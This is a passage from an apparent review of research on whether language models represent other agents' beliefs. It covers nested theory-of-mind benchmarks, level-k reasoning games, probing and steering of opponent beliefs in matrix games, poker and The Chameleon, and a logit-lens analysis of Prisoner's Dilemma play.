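In Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark with beliefs nested up to four deep, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of four. In 85% of them, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's true location. High scores on such tests are weak evidence of nesting. Steele and colleagues' simplest second-order item has the same problem: if Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows that it's red, a model can ignore Anna and still answer "blue". (They found the separate router with items that contain three values, which leave room for the nested answer to differ from both Ben's belief and the truth.)

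You et al. wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell from 92.0% at first order to 32.5% at fourth. The average over four recent models fell from 73.5% to 20.0%. But these scores depend heavily on the answer format. Across all the questions about the narrative versions of the stories, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it had to produce an answer and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. People also did badly on the fourth-order questions. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of them right.

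The more informative results come from interventions on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. You et al. hid one paragraph of the story at a time while the model processed the question and answer. Hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full question made a correct answer more than 100,000 times less likely, while hiding the paragraphs that settle the shorter openings had little effect. When the model had instead given the answer to a shorter opening, its answer usually depended on the paragraph for that opening. They also swapped single names in third-order questions and found that information about each character travels directly from the character's name to the end of the prompt, without passing through the other names.

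This looks like evidence against nesting, because a model that worked outward from Dan's belief to Carol's view of it, and so on to Amy, should depend on the intermediate steps. But a procedure can be correct without those steps. You and colleagues wrote a program that answers the questions perfectly when given a correct record of who saw what and who knew about it. It searches for the last event that settles the full question, without using the answers to the shorter ones. So the two models may represent who knows about whose knowledge without simulating one mind inside another, or they may have intermediate representations that these tests missed, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

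### Level-k reasoning

A model reading a story is told who saw what, but a player in a game has to work out what the others expect. One way to measure how far players take this reasoning is the game "guess two-thirds of the average", in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

People who pick at random will average about 50. If you expect that, you should pick 33.3. If you expect the others to have thought of this, you should pick two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2, and if you expect them to have thought of that too, you should pick 14.8. Level-k reasoning is a model of this kind of bounded depth, in which a level-0 player doesn't think strategically at all and a level-$k$ player best-responds to level-$(k-1)$ players. In this game, with enough players that one's own guess hardly moves the average, the choice at level $k$ is

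$$x_k = 50 \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k.$$

The numbers shrink toward zero, the Nash equilibrium. But reasoning more deeply isn't always better, because a player who picks 0 loses to one who picks 22.2 if everyone else picks 33.3.

Second-order beliefs first appear at level 2. A level-1 player only needs to predict a number, while a level-2 player who actually reasons this way believes that the others believe that everyone else picks at random.

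Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, gave this game and two others to models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. When told how deeply their opponents reasoned, most of the models could best-respond at fairly deep levels. Arithmetic was a major source of error in the guessing game. When free to choose their own depth, o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all stopped most often at level 3. They sometimes wrote out further steps and then went back, in 37% of games for Claude and 1.4% for DeepSeek R1. The models also made different assumptions about human and artificial opponents. In more complex games, they sometimes used equilibrium play or simple rules of their own instead of reasoning recursively. These rules were stable for each model and unlike known human biases.

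Choosing level 3 is sensible if one expects other people to reason about two steps deep. But economists have written about this game for decades, so a model could have learned both the sequence of numbers and how many steps people usually reason from text.

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also used a new game, with six unlabelled actions for each player, to rule out memorised answers. The game is poorly suited to the question here because both players get the same number of points in every cell of the payoff table, so a model that confused the other player's incentives with its own would still choose correctly.

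### What a move reveals about depth

A player's depth of reasoning can be inferred from its moves only if different depths lead to different moves, and in many games they don't. Suppose two players each request some of ten identical items, and get what they asked for only if the requests add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player asks for three, a level-1 player asks for seven, and a level-2 player asks for three, just like the level-0 player. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a more general version of this example and then constructs games without the problem.

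In the Ring 11–20 game, five players sit in a circle, and each receives the number of points they request, up to 20. Requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour earns 10 extra points, and requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour earns 3 extra. If a level-0 player requests 20, the best responses at successive levels are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and then the sequence repeats from 20. Each level up to nine has its own number, and because the sequence sometimes jumps up, a model can't continue it by subtracting 3 each time.

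Four models played this game and three others. When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but its move was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time. It usually computed each best response correctly but stopped one step early.

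Prompts that state the opponents' depth remove much of what makes the problem strategic. In another condition, the models had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves. When those moves were close to perfect best responses, accuracy was 81% to 91% in a modified two-player 11–20 game, 55% to 66% in the ring, 10% to 18% in an auction, and at most 2.5% in a bargaining game. Some failures occurred even though the model had written out an accurate estimate of the opponent. In the deepest trials, the models usually identified the opponent almost exactly but still made the level-0 move, in 64 cases out of 80.

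Zhang and Sarkar found that each model was more accurate in trials where it wrote something like "the opponent expects me to choose X". For example, DeepSeek v4 Pro was right in 21.4% of these trials and 10.4% of the others. They conclude that such reasoning helps, but the models may also write more of it in easier trials. The pattern doesn't hold across models. Sonnet 4.6 wrote such sentences least often, in 6% of trials, but its figures imply the highest overall accuracy of the four.

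GPT-5 seems to adapt its depth to the opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had it play 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, against programs that reason at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs, and it did better the deeper the program reasoned, while people did worse. The researchers also fitted a model of changing beliefs to the choices. In the rounds where this model gave a clear estimate (a little over half), GPT-5 played one level above its opponent more often than at any other level.

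This is good evidence that GPT-5 finds moves that beat these programs. It's weaker evidence that GPT-5 finds them through beliefs about beliefs, because rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, and three best responses in a row lead back to the starting move. Suppose level-0 play means repeating one's last move, and the opponent has just played rock. A level-1 player answers with paper, a level-2 opponent who expects this plays scissors, and a level-3 player beats that with rock. The level-3 move is the same as the opponent's last move, so a player who copies that move appears to reason three levels deep without any recursion.

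The depth of reasoning that best fits a player's choices doesn't show whether its beliefs are accurate. In Sohail and colleagues' other game, an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer before each choice, a model with second-order beliefs fit Gemini's choices best, but Gemini's predictions were right less often than chance. The fit can't show whether Gemini had second-order beliefs that were wrong, or whether something else produced choices like those of a player with such beliefs.

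The same gap exists in the guessing game, where a choice of 22.2 fits level 2. A player who saw last round's average of 33.3 and expects no change will also pick 22.2, as will one who remembers the number from an economics textbook. A player who computes it by recursion can multiply 50 by two-thirds twice without attributing the intermediate result to anyone's beliefs.

### Recursion on the page

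Many of the models in these experiments write out a chain of thought before they choose, so the recursion may be spread over several sentences of text rather than contained in the activations at any one point. Suppose a model writes, "If everyone picks at random, the average is 50. They will realise this and pick 33. So I should pick 22." When it produces 22, the number 33 is already in the text, and the model only has to take two-thirds of it. The activations at that point need not contain the belief that led to 33, let alone a belief about a belief.

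Sonnet 4.6's mistakes fit this picture, since its individual steps were mostly correct and the number of steps was wrong. So do the scores on You and colleagues' stories, which rise when the models can write before answering. The figures are averages over four models, in per cent (the first row also includes versions of the stories written as dialogues):

| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
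|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| With a chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

With extended thinking, in which a model can write at length before it answers, the averages were 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth.

A model that uses its chain of thought to work out what the other players expect is still reasoning recursively, and an overseer who reads the text may be able to follow the reasoning. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Zhang and Sarkar checked only whether the stated beliefs were consistent with the moves, which they mostly were when the prompt gave the opponents' depth of reasoning. Editing the chain of thought would test whether it affects the answer. If a researcher changes 33 to 40 and the model then picks about 26.7, the last step uses the text, but if it still picks 22, the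 answer didn't depend on the edited number.

Probing experiments also have to account for this. If a probe decodes "the opponent is at level 1" after the model has written "they will pick 33", it may only be recovering information already in the text. The baseline that predicts the variable from the raw prompt should therefore also include the chain of thought.

To look for recursion in the activations, a researcher could make the model answer immediately in a game with an unfamiliar sequence, such as the ring. Against level-3 neighbours the correct request is 18, and a model that computes it step by step should pass through 17, 14 and 11. Replacing its internal representation of 14 with that of 15 should then change the answer to 19, because the best response to 15 is 12 and the best response to 12 is 19. This would establish iteration within a single pass through the network, but the model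 could be iterating a rule about numbers without representing any player. Distinguishing that from reasoning about players requires a case where the numbers stay the same and someone's beliefs change, such as a game in which only the opponent's belief about the model's payoffs is different.

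## Decoding an opponent's strategy and testing whether the model acts on it

The level-k experiments used a model's moves and written reasoning as evidence of how it represented its opponent. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu decoded facts about the opponent from a model's activations just before it moved, then tested whether changing the decoded information would change the move.

### Three games with something to infer

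They used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games.

The simplest setting is a repeated matrix game. In each round, the model and one opponent simultaneously choose action A or B. The payoffs differ from game to game. The opponent's strategy is a fixed probability of playing A, which the model has to estimate from past moves alone.

Generalised Kuhn poker enlarges a tiny poker game that game theorists use as a textbook example. Three players each get one secret card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet in up to three rounds. The highest card wins. The fact to infer is an opponent's card.

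The Chameleon is a party game for four players. Everyone sees a list of 16 words, and three players know which one is the secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, has to infer it from what the others say. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret word, and then everyone votes on who they think the chameleon is. If the secret word is "industrial revolution", saying "factory" convinces the others that you know it but also helps the chameleon guess it.

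Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its action. They used 4,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker games and 1,168 games of The Chameleon, and kept a fifth of each for testing. For the verbal probes, they added a question, such as which card Player 0 most likely has, to the same prompt.

The linear probes did better than the verbal ones on the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity, and worse only on the secret word. In most cases, the gap also appeared in the Qwen3 models before instruction tuning, so this tuning doesn't seem to be its main cause.

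This comparison gives the linear probes an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled games, while the language model had to answer without any examples. If the model's stated probabilities were systematically too moderate, for example, fitting a correction to them on the same training games might narrow the gap. Sobotka and colleagues also warn that the more accurate estimate isn't necessarily the one that drives the model's moves.

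In the poker result, any guess better than card counting has to come from the bets, because a player who holds the 4 and only counts cards will consider each of the other 19 cards equally likely. But big bets go with high cards in nearly every poker game, so a probe could succeed on that association alone. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, separated card counting from reasoning about the opponent in a two-player poker game. They compared 1,084 beliefs stated by Llama 3.1 70B with the probabilities from counting cards and with those from a Bayesian calculation that also used the opponent's actions. The stated beliefs were closer to the card-counting probabilities, but only by 0.014 on a distance measure that can't exceed 1. The study tested only stated beliefs, so the model's activations may contain a better estimate.

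### What a weighted sum of the prompt can't supply

The most important comparison for the question of representation is between the linear probe and a predictor without access to the activations. This predictor used the payoff table, every past action and payoff, the round number and, where relevant, the description of the opponent's possible types. It nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy but stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type.

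The reason lies in the arithmetic. Estimating the strategy takes only a count of the opponent's past actions, but an equilibrium is a different kind of quantity. Write $a$ for the model's payoff when both play A, $b$ when only the model does, $c$ when only the opponent does, and $d$ when both play B. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with no equilibrium in pure actions, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is

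$$q = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}.$$

In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, $a = 3.7$, $b = 9.1$, $c = 8.5$ and $d = 4.2$, so $q \approx 0.51$. The ratio $q$ can't, in general, be written as a weighted sum of the four payoffs.

The predictor fails on the opponent's type for a different reason. Seeing the opponent play A is evidence for the first type if that type plays A more often than the second, and evidence against it if it plays A less often. The effect of the past action therefore depends on the stated strategies, and a weighted sum of the inputs can't capture that dependence. The linear probe also computes only a weighted sum, so its success means that the network has already done some of the work of combining the action with the strategies.

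The objection to this baseline was that a network with random weights would also combine its inputs. Another of Sobotka and colleagues' measurements partly answers it. They calculated how many bits it takes to send the opponent's type to someone who has the activations and retrains a probe as the labels arrive. Without the activations, each label takes one bit. Activations from the early layers did not reduce this figure. Those from the best layers reduced it to about 0.54 bits in Llama (layer 40) and 0.55 in Qwen3 (layer 50), but only to 0.83 in gpt-oss (layer 20). Early layers already mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, so if any such mixture were enough, they should have reduced the figure too. The pattern looks more like Othello-GPT, which built up the board over several layers, than like the poker network, where the information faded.

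Accuracies were similar when Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels A and B, renamed the actions Z and Y, or cast the model as a chief executive choosing a business strategy, although in the business version the smaller models' accuracy on the opponent's strategy was much lower. Rerunning the experiment on each version shows that the information is present each time. Training a probe on one version and testing it on another without retraining is a stricter test.

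*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, includes a test of this kind in its definition of "encode". The same linear readout has to give the opposite answer when only the direction of causation in the prompt changes, and sham and random readouts of the same shape have to stay at chance. For the matrix games, a researcher could swap the two types' strategies in the prompt and leave the history unchanged. A probe that decodes the type should then switch its answer, while one that uses only the history will not.

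### Inferring a type from what the opponent wants

In one set of matrix games, the prompt describes two types of opponent and the model has to work out which one it faces. Sobotka and colleagues varied how many steps, or hops, of inference this takes:

| | What the prompt gives for each type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | How often it plays A | Type 1: 28%; type 2: 63% |
| Two hops | How often it plays A in blue rounds and in red rounds | Type 1: 50% and 82%; type 2: 80% and 5% |
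| Three hops | Only the payoffs | Two payoff tables |

The three-hop condition comes closest to testing whether a model represents another player's incentives. The model has to work out how an opponent with each set of payoffs would play and then compare that with how this opponent has played.

The linear probes' accuracy dropped below 65% at two hops and fell further or levelled off at three, in some cases close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more flexible probe with two hidden layers declined in the same way, so the low accuracy isn't only due to the probes being linear.

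Some of the decline could come from the games. In the three-hop prompt that contains the payoffs above, the first type plays A 51% of the time in equilibrium. The other type, whose payoffs are 5.0, 8.8, 8.6 and 0.4 in the same order, plays A 70% of the time. These strategies are so similar that a perfect Bayesian who watched 15 rounds would identify the type in only about 78% of games. A probe's accuracy therefore has to be compared with this ceiling rather than 100%.

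This explanation doesn't account for the two-hop results. In the example in the table, a few red rounds are enough to distinguish an opponent who plays A 82% of the time from one who plays it 5% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, were more accurate at two hops than at one. The open models had enough evidence but failed to combine it in a single pass. At three hops, weak evidence and a failure to reason about incentives are harder to tell apart.

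Sobotka and colleagues also counted how often the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type. For this test, they gave the models the payoffs in all three conditions. The rate fell from one hop to two, as the probes' accuracy had. At three hops it rose to its highest level, 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3, even though the probes were least accurate there.

One explanation that the researchers offer is that the models act on the history and the payoffs directly, without first working out a type. That would be sensible, since someone who has seen an opponent play A in ten rounds out of 15 can respond to that without asking what kind of person does this. (They also suggest that the extra strategies listed in the other prompts may mislead the models.)

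In a mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy makes the other indifferent between the actions they mix. For example, A and B both earn the model about 6.4 points against the opponent with $q = 0.51$. If the opponents in the three-hop games play such strategies, both actions are best responses, and a high score may also reflect little more than how the scoring treats ties. We would want the score on games where one action is clearly better before concluding that the models play well without representing the type.

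### How a belief should move

A good estimate of the opponent should also change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a measure of this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, for the probabilities a model assigns to text. Sobotka and colleagues applied the coefficient to decoded and stated beliefs about other players.

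Let $\hat b_t(1)$ be the probability of type 1 that the probe decodes after round $t$, and $\hat b_t(2)$ the probability of type 2. The observed update is the change in the log-odds,

$$\hat\Delta_t = \log\frac{\hat b_t(1)}{\hat b_t(2)} - \log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(1)}{\hat b_{t-1}(2)}.$$

Bayes' rule requires this to equal the shift given earlier, $\Lambda_t = \log\big(\pi_1(a_t)/\pi_2(a_t)\big)$, for the opponent's latest action $a_t$. The coefficient for round $t$ is the correlation, across many games, between the observed and required updates.

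In the one-hop example, suppose that the probe starts at 50% for type 1, and that the opponent plays A and then B:

| Opponent plays | Required update | Decoded probability of type 1 | Observed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.81 | 50% → 40% | −0.41 |
| B | +0.67 | 40% → 48% | +0.33 |

A Bayesian would have gone from 50% to 31% and then to 46%. The probe moves in the right direction each time but only half as far. If it did this in every game, the correlation coefficient would still be 1, because it ignores the overall size of the updates. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed updates to required ones, which would be 0.5 here.

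The original coefficient uses the model's own likelihoods, so it measures whether the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A model that misjudges the evidence can still score well. In the matrix games, the prompt states how each type plays, so the required updates are correct. For the other two games, Sobotka and colleagues had to get the likelihoods from a language model, for example by asking how the opponent's model would bet with each possible card.

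Early in the games, the decoded beliefs were much more coherent than the stated ones, and in the matrix games the slope was close to 1. This is good evidence that the decoded beliefs initially met the requirement of responding properly to new evidence. But their coefficient fell below half of its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The slope fell too, so the decoded beliefs began to change too little. Stated beliefs also lost coherence as the games went on, though more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

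Sobotka and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from Bayesian reasoning, but a simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern. The activations may store the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A. In round 3, another A can raise that share from 1/2 to 2/3, or by 17 percentage points. In round 15, it can raise it from 7/14 to 8/15, or by only 3 points. A probe that reads the share would then show smaller and smaller updates, and a fixed amount of noise would increasingly weaken the correlation. For a Bayesian, an A shifts the log-odds by the same −0.81 in every round. If the slope shrank in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, this would suggest that the model keeps a running average of the opponent's behaviour rather than a belief about its type.

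The models also don't encode all rounds equally well. Probes learned to recover the opponent's first and last actions from Llama's activations after about 20 passes through the training data, but took longer to recover the actions in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues point out that an opponent might exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. The success of that strategy depends on whether the rounds that are harder to decode also influence the model's choices less, which decoding alone can't show.

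### Changing the belief and watching the move

To test whether the decoded estimates affect the model's actions, Sobotka and colleagues used each probe's weights as a steering vector. In a matrix game, they pushed the activations toward a different opponent strategy, then compared the steered model's play with its play in a counterfactual game where the opponent had that strategy.

A trial counted as a success if steering brought the model's action probabilities closer to those in the counterfactual game. With two actions, the distance is the difference in the probability of A. Suppose a model plays A 40% of the time without steering, and 70% of the time when the opponent has the target strategy. If steering raises the 40% to 50%, the distance shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and the trial is a success, even though the model has made only a third of the required change. A vector with no systematic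 effect would succeed in about half of the trials.

Steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, but in around 50% for gpt-oss in Kuhn poker, which is no better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the decoded beliefs weakly influence actions.

The 70% is hard to interpret because in many matrix games the opponent's strategy shouldn't matter. If the model's four payoffs are random and independent, one action is dominant in half of all games, and a rational player would choose it both before and after steering. (The sample game in the verbal probe's prompt has a dominant action: B earns 9.6 rather than 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 rather than 4.4 if the opponent plays B.) If steering moved play toward the counterfactual in half of the games with a dominant action by chance, an overall rate of 70% would imply a strong effect, 90%, in the games where the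 opponent's strategy does matter. If the rate were 70% in both groups, the vector would be changing the choice even where beliefs are irrelevant, which would suggest that it acts directly on the preference for A or B. Reporting the two groups separately would distinguish these cases, and the games with a dominant action would serve as a control in which behaviour should stay the same.

The choice of layer adds some doubt. Sobotka and colleagues steered at the layer where the probe had worked best, which for the opponent's strategy was layer 10 in both Qwen3 and the 80-layer Llama. Because that layer is so early and the raw prompt predicts the strategy nearly as well, the probe may be detecting little more than a count of the opponent's moves. Also, the direction that is best for reading a variable, which the probe's weights give, isn't always the best for changing it.

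They also put the decoded belief into words, telling the model in the prompt how likely the opponent was to play A. This changed the models' choices much more than steering did, but it didn't reliably earn them more points. So part of the problem seems to be in using the belief. Even with a correct estimate, a model still has to multiply it by the payoffs and compare the two totals, and these models had to do this without writing anything down.

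Another part of the problem is that Llama favored the action labeled A, regardless of the opponent. It often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but when B was the best response, the probabilities it gave B were lower and widely spread. Llama still preferred A after Sobotka and colleagues switched the order of the actions, which suggests that the bias was toward the letter rather than the action listed first. GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward B. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced Llama's bias, and models that reason in writing mostly lacked such a bias.

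A bias like this can hide a belief's influence on the model's choices. Suppose the belief shifts the log-odds by 1.5 toward the better action, and a bias toward the letter A adds 1 to the log-odds of A in every game. The model then plays A with probability 92% when A is better but plays B with probability only 62% when B is better, even though the belief has the same influence in both cases. Averaging the model's choices over both labellings of the actions would remove most of the bias and give a cleaner estimate of the belief's influence.

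### How much a best response would gain

Sobotka and colleagues compared the model's own play in the matrix games with a strategy of always playing the best response to the opponent's strategy as decoded from the model's activations. The best response earned more in about 95% of games, which seems to show that models regularly fail to use information about the opponent that is present in their activations.

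Much of this follows from the way the comparison works. The model's own play is a probability for each action. Let $p$ be its probability of taking the better action and $D$ the difference in expected payoff between the two actions. Taking the better action every time then gains

$$(1-p)\,D,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 1. A model that chose correctly 99% of the time would lose this comparison in every game in which the decoded belief pointed to the better action. So the 95% is mainly a measure of how often the decoded belief points to the better action.

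Even a crude belief is enough to pick the better action in most games. Suppose a player ignores the history and assumes that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B. In the half of games with a dominant action, this player always picks the better action. In the rest, the player picks it about 72% of the time if the payoffs and the opponent's probability of playing A are uniformly random, as they are in these games. The average over all games is about 86%. The decoded beliefs improve on that by about nine percentage points, which is a real contribution but much smaller than the 95% suggests.

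The size of the gain is more informative than its frequency. If the models typically gave the better action a probability of 95%, they would be using their estimates well by ordinary standards, but the letter bias suggests that they often give it a much lower probability when it is labeled B.

Sobotka and colleagues could only use stated beliefs for GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because these models' activations aren't public. In games with two actions, playing the best response to GPT-5.4 mini's stated belief would have earned more than its own play in just 8.5% of trials, but this share rose to 28.1% with three actions. A share as low as 8.5% requires a model to put nearly all its probability on one action and usually pick the right one. The gap between beliefs and actions therefore seems to have nearly closed for this model in the simplest games, but it seems to return when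 there is one more action to choose from.

### Knowledge the model wastes, or a fact the probe found

These results may mean that the model has a belief about its opponent but uses it poorly. Alternatively, the probe, which was trained on the true answers, may be finding information that the model never uses as a belief about anyone.

Sobotka and colleagues think the difference matters less than it seems. Each component of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so every later component can read whatever a linear probe can. Once the opponent's strategy is available in this form, the model only has to compare two expected payoffs. They argue that if it doesn't, it has failed to use the information, either because it makes the final choice badly or because the information never reaches the point where the model makes its choice.

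They also found that in Llama, the opponent's type becomes decodable abruptly around layer 30 and remains so up to the last layers. The model's coming action becomes more predictable later, between layers 35 and 40. We would expect this order if the type informed the action, and the fact that the type remains decodable counts against the idea that later layers overwrite the estimate. But the type could become decodable first without influencing the action.

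Information that a probe can decode isn't necessarily a belief the model holds. The activations at one token have thousands of dimensions, and a probe can pick any weighting of them that fits the true answers. The network may never have learned to use that weighting. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about models during training, citing work that found task information decodable before the model's behaviour reflected it. Calling such information an unused belief assumes that it was supposed to guide the action.

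Similar gaps appear in tasks with no other players. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points. But AUROC measures how well the classifier's scores rank the cases, while the 45.1% depends on how readily the model flags a hazard. A model could rank the cases perfectly and still flag only 45.1% of the hazards if it rarely flagged cases. A fairer comparison would set the classifier's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the written answers did.

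Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss 20B as it walked through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They define the gap as the value lost by the chosen action compared with the best action under the decoded belief $b$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_b[g(a')] - \mathbb{E}_b[g(a)],$$

where $g(a)$ is the value of the square that action $a$ leads to. Unlike the share of games in which a best response would do better, $R$ measures how much the model loses. Averaged over 3,194 decisions, it fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The decoded belief became less certain over the same period, so the improvement didn't come from a sharper picture of the grid.

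These figures depend on values that Okcu and colleagues had to infer from the model's choices. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of its immediate actions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so the larger gap before reasoning may partly reflect inaccuracies in those values. Matrix games avoid this problem because the prompt states the payoffs.

When they transplanted written reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text. Editing highly decodable activations during the reasoning had much less effect. This resembles Sobotka and colleagues' finding that a belief stated in the prompt changes play more than a steering vector does. But the decisions here involved no opponent, so weak steering in the games is poor evidence of a difficulty specific to other players.

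*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that even when models wrote out their reasoning in poker, their actions sometimes diverged from it. Training them on better play improved how the reasoning read, but it wasn't enough to make their play accurate.

The evidence so far better fits the view that the probe found something about the opponent's type that the model doesn't use as a belief. If the models used an estimate of the type to choose their moves, they should have played worse where that estimate was worst, but at three hops they apparently played better. The opponent's strategy is a better candidate for a belief because steering along it changes the model's play, although the raw history predicts the strategy almost as well as the activations do. The activations also contain information about the equilibrium that no weighted sum of the prompt supplies, but these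 experiments didn't steer along it, and language models often fail to play equilibria in unfamiliar games.

Erasing the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy would be more informative here than adding one. If the model's play depends on the decoded strategy, removing the corresponding direction from the activations should make it play as it would without any information about the opponent. It should still choose the dominant action if there is one, and otherwise do about as well as a player who assumes that A and B are equally likely. If it plays as well as before, it was getting its estimate of the opponent from somewhere else.

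## Equilibrium play and the words Cooperate and Defect

If a probe can decode a game's equilibrium from a model that plays something else, either another process in the model overrides the equilibrium or the model never had it in a usable form. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) argue for an override in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They studied the instruction-tuned versions of four open models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B.

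### Fifty rounds of the named game

Two copies of a model play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting alone). The prompt names the game, calls the actions Cooperate and Defect, and states that the equilibrium is for both to defect. Under direct prompting the model answers with one word, and in another condition it writes a chain of thought first.

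To measure how far a pair is from equilibrium, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare the share of rounds in which each player took each action with the equilibrium shares. If the players cooperate in shares $x$ and $y$ of the rounds, their distance from mutual defection is

$$d = \sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2},$$

which is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The average distances were:

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
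|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Under direct prompting, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the cooperation a complete failure to play Nash, but this is clearly true only of a single round. The goal in their prompt is the highest total payoff "over many rounds", and they don't announce a last one. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating earns an expected total of $3/(1-\delta)$, while defecting now earns $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good whenever $\delta \geq 1/2$, so constant mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

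The larger models also respond to their opponent. When one of them played Llama-3-8B under direct prompting, the average distance was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in only about two or three of the 50 rounds. A player that understands repeated games would behave like this, but so would one that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

### Reading a prediction from every layer

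A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the last layer's activations by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the activations of earlier layers, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. For the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the scores are

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell),$$

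where $W_U$ is the matrix and Norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the scores for the two action words and converted them into two probabilities that sum to 1.

In Llama-3-8B (layers 0 to 31), Defect was more probable than Cooperate up to layer 23. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 0.952 at layer 30 and fell to 0.393 at the final layer. In both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it peaked at 0.970, then ended at 0.821 in Llama and 0.589 in Qwen. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that Defect, the equilibrium action, is more probable for most of the network's depth, that a "cooperative override" then raises the probability of Cooperate, and that the final layer determines how much of that increase remains.

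A simpler explanation for the early preference for Defect is that the network tends to repeat frequent words. The prompts behind these curves contain a made-up history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players always defected, so the word "Defect" appears in them dozens of times. Such a network would favour the word without representing the equilibrium. A probe for the equilibrium action couldn't show which explanation is right, because the equilibrium is the same in every prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained no such probe, since Llama-3-8B preferred Defect on all 100 of their test prompts.

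The surge is also hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes earlier layers already use the format the last layer expects, and that its results are correlational. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. Restricting the lens to two words adds another problem, because 0.952 can come from comparing two unlikely words. Without any intervention, Llama-3-8B continued these prompts with "Please respond with your answer", so it wasn't about to name an action.

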